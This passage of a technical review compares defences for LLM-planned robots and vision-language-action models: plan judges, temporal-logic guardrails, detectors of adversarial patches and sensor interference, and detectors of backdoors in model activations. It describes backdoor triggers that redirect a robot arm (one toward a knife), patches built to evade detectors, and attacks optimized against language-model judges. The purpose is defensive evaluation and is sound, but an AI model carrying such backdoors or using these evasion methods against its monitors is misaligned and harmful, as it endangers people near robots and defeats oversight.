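| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 78.7% | 92.4% | higher |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53.2% | 91.4% | higher |
| Phi-4 | 50.7% | 90.3% | higher |

PROTEA helped the three models that had missed the most. Removing irrelevant objects by itself raised their detection rates by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and judging the plan step by step with a memory raised them further. The other three models' detection rates barely rose, and their precision dropped to 80.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 75.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 68.9% for Grok-3-mini.

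These drops are more serious than they look. The number of false alarms roughly doubled for GPT-4o-mini, rose almost sixfold for Grok-3-mini and rose more than eightfold for GPT-OSS-120B. These changes can be calculated from precision and detection rate because both methods judged the same plans.

Most of the false alarms came from judging a step too early or too strictly. The models flagged a robot for approaching a trash can before it had thrown anything away. They also flagged wasteful actions, such as discarding clean towels, and redundant ones, such as turning on a light after switching off another. Some false alarms came from misreading a command, such as taking "put back" to mean only returning a cup to its original place.

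The misses had other causes. A judge might approve putting a spoon in a bowl and later approve microwaving the bowl, without connecting the two. It might not recognize that a credit card is worth more than the other things people throw away. Every model found the loss of important items the hardest harm to detect, though PROTEA did better on it than the simpler methods. In some cases the second model call had updated the scene incorrectly, so the memory was wrong.

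HarmPlan hides its attacks among ordinary steps but does not design them to fool a particular judge, so the detection rates are upper limits. The models it tests are also small or fairly old, and a current one might connect the spoon with the microwave more reliably. It is less clear that better models would raise fewer false alarms, since the models with the highest detection rates in this test lost the most precision when they judged step by step.

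### Logic compared with a model's judgement

Wang and colleagues tested several guardrails, though not PROTEA, on the same household tasks, so their results can be compared directly. AgentSpec checks each action against fixed rules. RoboSafe also uses rules, but a language model writes them and reasons about every action. Llama Guard 3 Vision is a trained safety classifier. EMBGuard (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is a small model trained to judge an action together with a camera image and to explain the risk in words.

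The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. Without a guardrail, 41.9% of the attacks ended in harm. The two trained models received only text here. The last column shows the guardrail's own running time per safe task, which Wang and colleagues measured with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Guardrail | Attacks in which it intervened | Attacks that ended in harm | False alarms per safe task | Time taken |
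|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentSpec | 20.1% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard | 7.3% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.59 s |
| RoboSafe | 77.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.81 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 51.7% | 20.2% | 18.4% | under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | 59.7% | 18.2% | 26.8% | under 1 s |

The logic-based checks catch fewer kinds of hazard than the trained models but raise fewer false alarms. RoboGuard and AgentSpec flag only what a rule forbids, so they allow most safe tasks but miss hazards that no rule mentions. The trained models can catch some of those hazards, but they also block roughly one safe task in four or five. RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked three quarters of the safe tasks, which would make it useless in practice. Even RoboGuard's false alarm rate of 3.3% would mean one or two false alarms a day for a robot that receives 50 orders.

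The trained models also raised more false alarms when they checked the plan instead of the user's instruction. Llama Guard's false alarms rose from 2.7% of safe tasks to 18.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that single actions look riskier out of context, which is similar to what happened with PROTEA. Giving EMBGuard the camera image it was designed to use reduced its false alarms from 26.8% to 18.1%, but it also reduced the share of attacks in which EMBGuard intervened from 59.7% to 30.6%.

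A good test of false alarms must include safe orders that resemble the attacks. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies for concentrating on how many attacks a defence blocks. Their benchmark pairs a harmful and a harmless order for the same scene, such as smashing a water bottle against the counter and putting the bottle away in a drawer. A judge that reacts only to breakable objects would flag both orders.

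Logic explains an alarm better than a model does because it identifies the formula and the step that violated it. Anyone who reads G(!switchoff(oven)), which means "never switch off the oven", can see that the formula is wrong and correct it. A model's explanation is easier to read but harder to verify, because it can sound just as convincing when the verdict is mistaken. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which uses temporal logic to check the plans of software agents, points out that attackers can also optimize their inputs against a language model that acts as a judge. That attack doesn't work on RoboGuard's automaton, though the model that writes its formulas can still make mistakes.

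Some newer systems combine the two approaches. In the study that re-tested RoboGuard, Taheri and colleagues also propose RuleGraph, which keeps its rules in ordinary language. It writes and checks a separate plan for each rule, then merges the plans. Software tests whether each plan is physically possible, and a model judges whether it obeys the rule. The model isn't given the planner's justification, so a persuasive argument can't influence its judgment.

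No attack succeeded against RuleGraph on either set of instructions, and it handled 83.5% of the longer ones correctly, compared with RoboGuard's 16.5%. It also completed all 40 safe instructions in a separate test. The true attack success rate could still be as high as 3%, because the estimate rests on 97 attempts with no successes. RuleGraph needs many model calls because each rule has its own cycle of planning and judging, with up to seven rounds.

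### The delay before the robot moves

The user's wait depends mainly on how often the check calls a language model. RoboGuard spent most of its 7.59 seconds writing the formulas, which don't depend on the user's order. In principle the robot could prepare them whenever the map changes, so that only the automaton has to run when an order arrives. Each plan RoboGuard rejects also lengthens the wait, because it leads to another round of planning.

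PROTEA makes about two model calls for every action, one to judge it and one to update the scene. In a trial on 18 plans, it made 22 to 26 calls per plan. The average time per plan was 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. A household robot could shorten the wait by starting on the approved steps while the judge checks the later ones, but it might then have already poured bleach into a cup by the time a later step raises the alarm.

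Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, measured the trade-off between security and speed for single commands on a small robot car. A second language model compared each command with the user's instruction before the car acted on it. This reduced the attack success rate from 83% to about 20%, but increased the time from instruction to movement from under one second to between eight and nine seconds. If the car needed ten commands in a row, it would wait almost a minute and a half in total. That delay may be acceptable for tidying a room, but not for reacting to people walking past.

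A fast check of the instruction can stop an attack sooner than a check of the plan, which has to wait for the planner to finish. For the attacks it intercepted, Llama Guard took 2% to 6% of the time of an unguarded run when it checked the instruction, and 30% to 88% when it checked the plan.

### Why a VLA needs a different check

The automaton can't directly check a VLA that outputs only motion, because it needs named actions such as goto(region_1) or switchon(oven). Someone would first have to translate the movements into named events, and recognizing that a particular arm movement means "reaching for the bleach" is itself difficult.

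There is also no complete plan to check in advance, because the later action chunks do not yet exist when the first one arrives. A checker can examine the current chunk, but pouring the bleach and serving the coffee may be dozens of policy queries apart.

*Pre-VLA* (2026) therefore moves the check to the chunk, using a small network that evaluates each proposed chunk before the robot executes it and can have the VLA produce another. This can prevent an imminent collision, but it doesn't test whether the robot should be doing the task at all. *Logic-VLA* (2026) keeps temporal logic but builds it into the model through further training, using a version of the logic that applies to continuous motion. This may make the robot follow a rule more often, but training alone doesn't raise an alarm when the robot breaks it.

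Some VLAs write a plan in words before they move. A plan check could examine that text, but the robot's motion would also need checking because it might not match the plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses this mismatch by having the VLA generate several action sequences, predicting the result of each, and using a vision-language model to judge which result fulfils the written plan.

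## Detecting manipulated camera images

A VLA produces no written plan to check, but it receives a camera image at every policy query, before it produces any motion. Choosing what to measure in that image is hard. Early tests on VIMA showed that how different an image looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does, so a detector needs to measure something closer to the attack's effect.

### Detectors that use only the image

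Many detectors of manipulated images come from research on image classifiers, networks that name what is in a picture. Each relies on attacks leaving some visual oddity. Wang, Xu and Li compare five of these detectors and propose an alternative in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*.

Deep kNN measures how far an image is from normal ones. A network converts a collection of normal images and the new image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe each image's content. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores the new image by the distance from its vector to the *k*-th nearest normal vector. With *k* = 5, a large score means that fewer than five normal images are close to the new one. The method makes no assumption about how normal images are distributed, and the search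 takes only milliseconds. But like other measures of unfamiliarity, the score also responds to harmless changes such as a new tablecloth.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced a test of how much a model's output depends on fine detail. The detector simplifies the image, for example by using fewer colour levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and runs the model on both versions. The prediction for a normal picture should hardly change, but an adversarial pattern often loses its effect, which makes the two predictions differ. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported a detection accuracy of 98.80% on small pictures of handwritten digits and 87.50% on small colour photographs, against attacks that weren't designed to avoid the detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed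 that stronger versions of known attacks easily avoided detection.

The other three detectors try to find the patch itself. Jedi calculates the entropy of each small window of the image, which is high when the pixel values are hard to predict:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in the window that have the value *i*. The entropy is 0 for a window filled with one shade of grey and 8 for a window in which 256 shades are equally common. A second network then fills out the high-entropy spots into the probable shape of the patch. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi detected about 90% of patches on average across several benchmarks. Jedi was originally designed to repair the image, but *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version that raises an alarm if the repair changes the model's prediction.

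LGS, from *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), measures gradients, the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Patches tend to concentrate sharp changes in one place, and LGS smooths those changes out. ARMOR measures attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the network's output. A patch often receives an abnormally large share of attention.

All of these oddities can have innocent causes. A patterned tea towel has high entropy and sharp gradients, and the model's attention should be on the object the robot is meant to grasp. Attacks can also avoid looking odd. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses an image-generating model to produce natural-looking patches that steer a VLA towards a chosen movement. Backdoor triggers can be ordinary objects, so researchers look for backdoors inside the model instead.

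### Comparing the image with the robot's joints

The camera image usually shows the robot's own arm, whose position the robot can also measure with its joint sensors. Wang, Xu and Li noticed that patches which work across many tasks distort how a VLA's visual features represent the robot. Some patches produce robot-like features where the patch lies, as if a second arm were in the picture. Others suppress the features of the real arm. This makes sense because almost every task depends on the arm's position, while a particular mug matters only in some. A patch can't change the joint sensors' readings, so a mismatch between those readings and the arm's position in the image is evidence of an attack.

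The first step is to calculate where the robot should appear in the image. Software takes points on the surface of a three-dimensional model of the wrist, palm and gripper, and uses the joint readings to calculate each point's current position in space. It then uses the camera's calibration (its position, direction and lens properties) to calculate where each point falls in the image. The VLA's visual encoder divides the image into a grid of cells, and every cell that contains at least one of these points belongs to the expected robot region.

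The next step is to find where the visual features place the robot. Wang, Xu and Li collected features from 1,000 normal frames for each of the four LIBERO task suites. From the cells in the robot region they calculated the mean, *μ*_R, and the covariance, *Σ*_R, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a cell with features *z* in a new image, the squared Mahalanobis distance is:

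*D*_R(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*_R)ᵀ *Σ*_R⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_R)

This is the squared distance from an average robot cell, adjusted for normal variation. With one feature, it is the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance. Suppose robot cells average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A cell with the value 14 then has a squared distance of 16 / 4 = 4. If the standard deviation were 1, the same cell would have a squared distance of 16, because a difference of 4 would be more unusual.

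The team calculated a second distance, *D*_B, in the same way from background cells. A cell's robot-likeness is *D*_B − *D*_R, which is high when the cell resembles the robot more than the background. The softmax function turns these values into weights that add up to 1 across the image, with most of the weight on the most robot-like cells.

The last step is to measure the gap between the two locations:

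*D*_PV = √(Σₖ *π*ₖ *d*ₖ²)

*π*ₖ is the weight of cell *k*, and *d*ₖ is its distance from the nearest cell in the expected robot region, which is zero for cells inside the region. In a made-up example, a normal image has 90% of its weight inside the region and 10% in cells 5 units away, so its score is √(0.1 × 5²) = √2.5 = 1.58. If a patch draws 70% of the weight to cells 10 units away, the score is √(0.7 × 10²) = √70 = 8.37. A threshold of 4 would separate the two images.

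A low score shows only that the robot-like weight lies where the robot should be, given its joint positions. The model may still have failed to recognize the mug, or even misrepresented the arm's shape.

### Tests against the image-only detectors

Wang, Xu and Li tested the method on OpenVLA and π0 with patches from four earlier studies. They also added a "phantom" image, which contains a second, natural-looking robot arm. For each attack and task suite, they compared 280 attacked images with 280 normal ones. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four suites.

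| Model and attack | Consistency check | Deep kNN | Feature Squeezing | Jedi | LGS | ARMOR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.954 |
| OpenVLA, UPA-RFAS | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.923 | 0.929 | 0.699 | 0.853 |
| OpenVLA, UMA | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.910 | 0.984 | 0.458 | 0.941 |
| OpenVLA, UADA | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.829 |
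| OpenVLA, UPA | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.929 | 0.699 | 0.857 |
| OpenVLA, TMA | 0.998 | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.983 | 0.379 | 0.959 |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.979 | 0.445 | 0.851 |
| OpenVLA, phantom arm | 0.974 | 0.781 | 0.533 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.509 |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.921 |
| π0, UPA-RFAS | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.566 | 0.971 | 0.765 | 0.439 |
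| π0, EDPA | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.711 | 0.985 | 0.765 | 0.513 |
| π0, phantom arm | 0.950 | 0.713 | 0.621 | 0.497 | 0.543 | 0.477 |

For ordinary patches, the consistency check does only slightly better than Deep kNN on OpenVLA and slightly worse on π0. Wang, Xu and Li suggest that the π0 patches look more irregular and are therefore easier to recognize as unfamiliar. The averages don't show some of Deep kNN's weak results. Its AUROC against TMA fell to 0.789 in the hardest suite, compared with 0.995 for the consistency check.

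LGS scored below 0.5 on three of the OpenVLA patches, so it usually rated the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. A likely reason is that a smooth patch covers some of the textured background, removing sharp changes from the picture. The Jedi and LGS results for UPA-RFAS and UPA on OpenVLA are identical to three decimal places, both on average and in the hardest suite. This may be a copying error, so those four values deserve some caution.

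The methods differ most on the phantom arm attack. Most of the image-only detectors do little better than guessing, because a second robot arm does not look odd. Only the joint readings show which arm is real. This test also suits the consistency check unusually well, since the team chose an attack that changes exactly what their detector measures.

To set a threshold without using any attacks, the team added random noise patches to normal images and kept the false-alarm rate on those images below 5%. The detector then caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images, respectively. At a rate of 1.7%, a normal rollout with 100 policy queries would have an 82% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Consecutive images are similar, so false alarms probably cluster in fewer rollouts, but a robot that called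 a person after every alarm could still call far too often.

### Masking the suspect region

False alarms matter less if the robot responds to them mildly. After an alarm, Wang, Xu and Li's software calculates how strongly each pixel affects the score, averaging the result over 16 slightly noisy copies of the image. It excludes the expected robot region, because the real arm also affects the score, and ranks the other cells. It then masks them one at a time until the score falls below the threshold or the number of masked cells reaches a limit. The masking happens inside the visual encoder and stops the remaining cells from drawing information from the masked ones.

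In simulation, the attacks reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%. The defence raised it to between 40% and 75%, compared with 53% to 78% under normal conditions. The defence changed the success rate under normal conditions by no more than three percentage points, so its occasional false alarms did little harm.

The team also tested the defence on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 normal trials but only 5 of 20 with a patch in view. With the defence running, the system detected the attack in all 20 trials and the arm succeeded in 16. The result is promising, but with only 20 trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%. The team gives no false-alarm rate for the real arm.

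*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) also projects the robot's shape into the image, but uses it to discount the attention the model normally gives the arm. Any strong attention that remains marks a suspect region. The software tries several edits there, such as blurring or filling in the region, and favours those that draw attention away from it and make the model's next action more certain. Under one attack, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. The rate was still 50.4% without the discount for the arm, so the robot's geometry contributed little to this result.

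RECLAIM increased the average time per control step from 265 to 549 milliseconds. The delay is uneven because every twentieth step includes a full search that takes almost six seconds. On the longest tasks, RECLAIM also lowered the success rate without an attack from 50% to 30%. That comparison used only 20 rollouts per condition, but the success rate on those tasks also fell by 25 percentage points in larger tests with two kinds of harmless patch.

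Detecting a patch doesn't guarantee that the robot can recover. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (*Detect and Suppress*, 2026) trained a linear probe to recognize a patch from a weighted sum of a VLA's internal activations. The probe detected 82% to 85% of attacked steps, with false alarms on 0.4% to 0.7% of normal ones. After each alarm, the software suppressed an internal feature linked to the patch. Under the heavier attack, this raised the success rate of the VLA π0.5 only from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without an attack. Telling the software exactly when the patch was present gave a success rate of 29.2%, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. Unlike the consistency check, the probe also needs attacked images for training.

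### Lighting changes, moved cameras and adaptive attackers

Even without an attack, changes in light and background can alter much of an image. Wang, Xu and Li used LIBERO-Plus, an extension of LIBERO, to test the detector under such changes without refitting it. The AUROC stayed between 0.905 and 1.000, with the two lowest values on the longest tasks. The detector still worked when the patch was only one to three grid cells from the robot, with an AUROC of at least 0.902.

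A moved camera is a harder problem because it makes the calibration wrong, so the arm appears in a different part of the image from where the joint readings place it. In simulation, the score distinguished a camera turned by 3 degrees from a correctly placed one with an AUROC of 0.849 on OpenVLA and 0.875 on π0. At 5 degrees, the AUROC was about 0.95 on both. An owner would want to know that someone has knocked the camera, but an alert that reported an attack would be wrong.

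The team also tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA. In one, they designed the patch to change the robot's visual features as little as possible. In the other, the attacker knew the whole detector and tried to keep *D*_PV low while still disrupting the robot's actions. In both attacks, patches that disrupted the robot were detectable, and patches that avoided detection did little more damage than random noise.

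This is better evidence than most detectors have. But both attacks were variants of UADA, and the team tested them on only one model and one LIBERO suite. Feature Squeezing also seemed effective until other researchers tried stronger attacks. An attacker might find a pattern that disrupts the actions without changing the robot's features.

### What the consistency check assumes and misses

The method assumes the joint readings are correct. An attacker who could falsify them might make them agree with a manipulated image, or keep the robot stopped with false alarms. The software also needs an accurate model of the robot, an up-to-date camera calibration, and a view in which at least part of the wrist or gripper should appear. If no cell belongs to the expected robot region, the formula has nothing to measure distances from.

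Even when all of these conditions hold, the detector can miss an attack that changes only how the model sees an object. If a patch makes the blue bowl look like the yellow duck, the arm still appears in the right place and the score stays low. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this gap but argue that such an attack may require detailed knowledge of the task and so be hard to reuse elsewhere.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, makes that argument less reassuring. It describes a single patch that an attacker can place beneath a chosen object to disrupt the robot's handling of it. The attacker can switch targets by moving the patch, without redesigning it. In simulation, one version lowered the average success rate from 95.5% to 35.3% on the model used to design it, and from 99.0% to 41.8% on another model, LaWAM. A random patch lowered LaWAM's success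 rate only to 92.3%.

An attack that targets an object can therefore still work across tasks and models. The patch might still disturb the robot's visual features enough to raise an alarm, but Liu, Lin and colleagues did not test it against the consistency check.

### Certified masking

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of masks arranged so that, wherever a patch of limited size lies, at least one mask covers it completely. The method doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or which features it changes, and the software doesn't need to identify which mask covers it.

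In an example with four masks, only mask 3 covers the patch. The software applies mask 1 and records the action chunk that the VLA proposes. It then pairs mask 1 with each of the other masks in turn and checks whether the proposed actions stay nearly the same. Masks 1 and 3 together hide the patch completely, so it can't affect the actions proposed with that pair. If the actions stay nearly the same in every check, those proposed with mask 1 alone must be close to actions that the patch didn't influence, and the robot carries them out. If they change in any check, the software starts again with another mask.

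Different masks hide different parts of the scene, so some disagreement is normal. Lu, Peng and colleagues measure this disagreement on normal rollouts and set a separate tolerance for each pair of masks. A rollout receives a certificate only if every policy query passes.

The guarantee covers any pattern, including one made by an adaptive attacker, as long as the attacked area in each camera view is a single connected region within the size limit. Square masks *M* pixels wide, placed every *s* pixels, can cover a patch up to *M* − *s* + 1 pixels wide. For example, masks 75 pixels wide placed every 38 pixels can cover a patch up to 38 pixels wide. Larger masks cover larger patches but hide more of what the robot needs to see.

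The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish its task. If the patch lies on the mug, the mask that hides the patch may hide the mug too, and the robot's actions can be consistent but wrong. To guarantee success, Lu, Peng and colleagues must also assume that actions close to those from the masked images are good enough to complete the task.

In simulation, robots defended against patches succeeded in 83.5% to 94.0% of rollouts, depending on the model, and 61.8% to 94.0% of rollouts were both successful and certified. On a real arm, a patch reduced successes from nine to four in ten trials. The defence raised them to six, but only three trials were both successful and certified. Two extra successes in ten trials are weak evidence of an improvement.

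A missing certificate would also make a poor alarm at these settings, because the tolerance the team chose for the main tests guarantees only that no more than half of normal rollouts will fail the consistency test. A looser tolerance would reject fewer normal rollouts but also weaken the certificate.

The other problem is time. With an 8-by-8 set of masks, one of the settings in the study, a query that passes at the first attempt needs 66 calls to the VLA, and the worst case needs more than 4,000. Zhu and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per step for OpenVLA, so at that speed 66 calls in a row would take more than 17 seconds. Parallel processing could shorten this but would require more hardware.

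### Light, laser and sound interference

Some attacks interfere with the sensor itself instead of putting a patch in the scene. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied six kinds of interference with cameras and two with microphones. They simulated the effects, then tested four VLAs on a real Franka arm picking up and placing a block. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded.

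| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser that blinds the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic signals | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Image cut and wrongly joined by electromagnetic signals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur caused by ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
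| Jammed microphone | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False voice command | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The failures included dropped objects, collisions, grasping the wrong object and erratic movement. For the newer models, the real results differed sharply from the simulation, although Lu, Chen and colleagues describe the two as strongly aligned. In simulation, π0-fast succeeded in at least 93% of rollouts on the two simplest task suites despite cut and wrongly joined images, yet it failed all ten real trials. Simulated tests of sensor interference may therefore make a robot look much safer than it is.

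When the false voice command told the robot to ignore its order and stay still, π0 and π0-fast almost always carried on with the original task. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized which actions belong to which scene. If so, they resist false orders partly because orders of any kind have little effect on them, so this resistance is not really a security feature.

The study offers a way to make models more robust but no detector. The team retrained the models on a mixture of normal and disturbed images, which lowered success under normal conditions by about 3% on average. For OpenVLA, retraining raised success under moderate ultrasound blur from 0% to 66.6% in one suite but left it at 0% for cut and wrongly joined images in another. Such training can also have hidden side effects. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), simple retraining against spotlights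 made the model ignore colour, which a robot needs when someone asks for the red block.

The consistency check might catch some of this interference. An image that is cut and wrongly joined can show the arm in the wrong place, and a blinded camera may not show it at all. But blur or coloured stripes could leave the arm recognizable and in its expected position, so the score might stay low. These are predictions, because Wang, Xu and Li tested patches and the phantom arm but not sensor interference. CertVLA's guarantee doesn't apply when the disturbance covers most of the picture.

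A detector can also measure interference inside the sensor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, use the "optically black" pixels that many cameras already contain. A cover blocks light from these pixels, so their values should stay close to a stable dark level whatever the scene. Electromagnetic interference changes them along with the rest of the image, and the detector raises an alarm when a value exceeds a threshold.

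An attacker usually has to disturb many rows of pixels to change the picture usefully. If the chance of avoiding detection in one row is *q*, and the rows are roughly independent, the chance of avoiding it in all *r* rows is *q*ʳ. Even if *q* is 90%, an attacker who disturbs 50 rows would escape detection only about 0.5% of the time.

The best AUROC was 99.6%, and the lowest equal error rate was 0.027. At the threshold that gives this error rate, the detector misses 2.7% of attacks and raises false alarms in 2.7% of normal cases. If it checked 30 frames a second separately, it would raise about 49 false alarms a minute, so a robot would need a stricter threshold or to combine evidence from several frames. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested camera boards in a laboratory, not on a moving robot whose motors produce electromagnetic noise. The method also can't detect projected light, which never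 reaches the covered pixels. Autonomous vehicles can compare the camera with radar or lidar to detect it, but many robot arms have only cameras.

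## Reading the model's internal activations for backdoors

An ordinary object can trigger a backdoor, so several research groups look for the trigger's effect on the VLA's activations instead of looking for the trigger in the camera image.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A backdoored model is trained on some examples that show the robot doing its job and others that pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns both behaviours, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can only test the normal one. *TMT* tested backdoored copies of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks. These models succeeded in 94% to 95% of rollouts without the trigger and in at most 0.4% with it.

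Training the model further on clean data may not remove the backdoor. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined INFUSE, an attack designed to survive such training. After the extra training, the model succeeded in 978 of 1,000 normal rollouts but in none of the 1,000 with the trigger.

The TMT experiments cover three attacks with different aims. When a white patch appears, *BadVLA* (2025) makes the robot fail by moving its arm away from the objects it should be handling. *DropVLA* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the gripper open, and in these experiments its trigger was a red dot in the image together with the word "carefully" in the instruction. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, which uses a physical object as the trigger and redirects the robot to a goal the attacker chooses.

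In one GoBA demonstration, a real robot arm was instructed to put a carrot in a pot. An eggplant on the table triggered the backdoor, and the arm instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. Only the choice of object was wrong, so a monitor that judges each movement separately would miss the attack. DropVLA is similarly hard to spot because a robot has to open its gripper at some point in almost any task.

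### How TMT works

To set up TMT, the owner records trigger-free rollouts from the same model that may contain the backdoor. TMT trains two small networks on these recordings, and each network produces a score at every policy query. TMT needs no examples of the attack and no clean copy of the model.

The first network learns what normal input looks like. A VLA turns the image and the instruction into tokens, each of which is a list of numbers, before they enter the main part of the model. Let *X* stand for the *N* tokens of one query, with *d* numbers in each. During training, TMT mixes normal tokens with random noise, and the network *f* learns to predict the noise minus the tokens. When the robot is working, TMT adds no noise. Because the noise averages zero, the best prediction is then simply −*X*, and the score is the average squared error:

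*s*_M = ‖*X* + *f*(*X*, 0; *c*)‖² / (*N d*)

The 0 means "no noise", and *c* is the average token from the previous query, which gives the network information about what the robot was just looking at. In effect, *f* has to return its input with the sign reversed, and it was trained only on normal tokens. If one of the numbers in a normal token is 3 and *f* returns −2.9, the squared error is 0.01. If an unfamiliar token contains a 5 and *f* returns −3.5, the squared error is 2.25.

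The second network learns how the activations normally change between layers. A trigger may leave the input tokens looking fairly normal and still lead to an unusual computation later on. If *H*_ℓ stands for the tokens at depth ℓ, the change to the next layer is:

Δ_ℓ = (*H*_ℓ₊₁ − *H*_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

Dividing by σ_ℓ, the typical size of the change at that depth, makes the layers comparable. The network *g* predicts this change from *H*_ℓ, and TMT calculates how wrong the prediction is for each token. The score is the average over the *K* tokens with the largest errors:

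*s*_D = (1 / *Kd*) Σᵢ ‖*g*(*H*_ℓ, ℓ)ᵢ − Δ_ℓ,ᵢ‖²

A trigger may affect only a few tokens, and averaging over all of them would hide it.

TMT sets its thresholds using normal rollouts held out from training. For the first score, it takes the highest value in each rollout, finds the 99th percentile of these maxima, and adds a margin based on how much they vary. For the second, it estimates how rarely a normal rollout scores that high. It raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

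The second score uses only one of the changes between layers, and TMT needs an earlier incident to choose which. The incident starts when the first network flags a rollout as suspicious while the robot repeats familiar tasks. If the changes between layers also look abnormal in that rollout, TMT selects the change that deviates most from normal and monitors it from then on. The paper calls such an incident "confirmed", but TMT confirms it from its own scores, without requiring a person or outside evidence to establish that an attack took place. A harmless but odd rollout could therefore lead TMT to monitor the wrong change.

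### Results on new and familiar tasks

In the main test, the team fitted TMT on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven. It detected 100% of BadVLA rollouts, 83.43% of GoBA rollouts and 73.6% of DropVLA rollouts. The table compares these results with a second test, in which TMT had normal rollouts from all the tasks, and shows what each network detected alone. Rates are per rollout. Delay is measured in policy queries and averaged over the attacked rollouts in which an alarm followed the trigger.

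| Attack | Tasks | Input network alone | Layer-change network alone | TMT | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadVLA | New | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | New | 0.57% | 83.43% | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | New | 15.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |
| BadVLA | Familiar | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% | 0 |
| GoBA | Familiar | 95.4% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% | 3.12 |
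| DropVLA | Familiar | 100% | 72% | 100% | 1.25% | 2.43 |

On familiar tasks, the input network makes most of the detections. On new tasks it is almost useless against GoBA, detecting it at a rate below its own false-alarm rate of 1.14%. The detections there come from the layer-change network, which depends on the earlier incident. The results on new tasks therefore apply only when the detector has already caught the backdoor once, and an owner can't count on them if the first attack comes during an unfamiliar task.

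A delay of 0.28 queries leaves little time for harm. The 5.68-query delay for DropVLA is more worrying, because the gripper may have opened and dropped its object well before the alarm.

The percentages are consistent with 350 rollouts per condition for BadVLA and GoBA and 250 for DropVLA. With no false alarms in 250 normal rollouts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.2%. TMT's AUROC on DropVLA was 1.000 on new tasks, so a lower threshold could have caught nearly all of the missed attacks with almost no extra false alarms. But an owner who has never seen the attack can't know where to set that threshold.

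TMT also detected GoBA on new tasks in two other VLAs. It caught 87.67% of attacked rollouts on π0.5, with no false alarms, and 83.33% on VLA-Adapter, with false alarms in 0.67% of normal rollouts. The average delay on VLA-Adapter was almost ten queries.

### Comparison with other detectors

The team adapted ten existing methods to the same test. STRIP disturbs the image and measures how much the model's output varies, while TeCo compares how severe different kinds of disturbance must be before the output changes. DeDe reconstructs the image and measures the reconstruction error. DUP-MS and Deep SVDD measure how far the activations are from normal ones. RND trains one network to imitate another on normal data and measures how much their outputs differ, and ReDiffuser's detector uses the same idea. LogpZO estimates how unusual an observation is, and FIPER was designed to predict failures.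 Of the ten, only TrustVLA was designed for VLA backdoors.

The table gives the results on new tasks, with the AUROC first, then the detection rate and the false-alarm rate per rollout.

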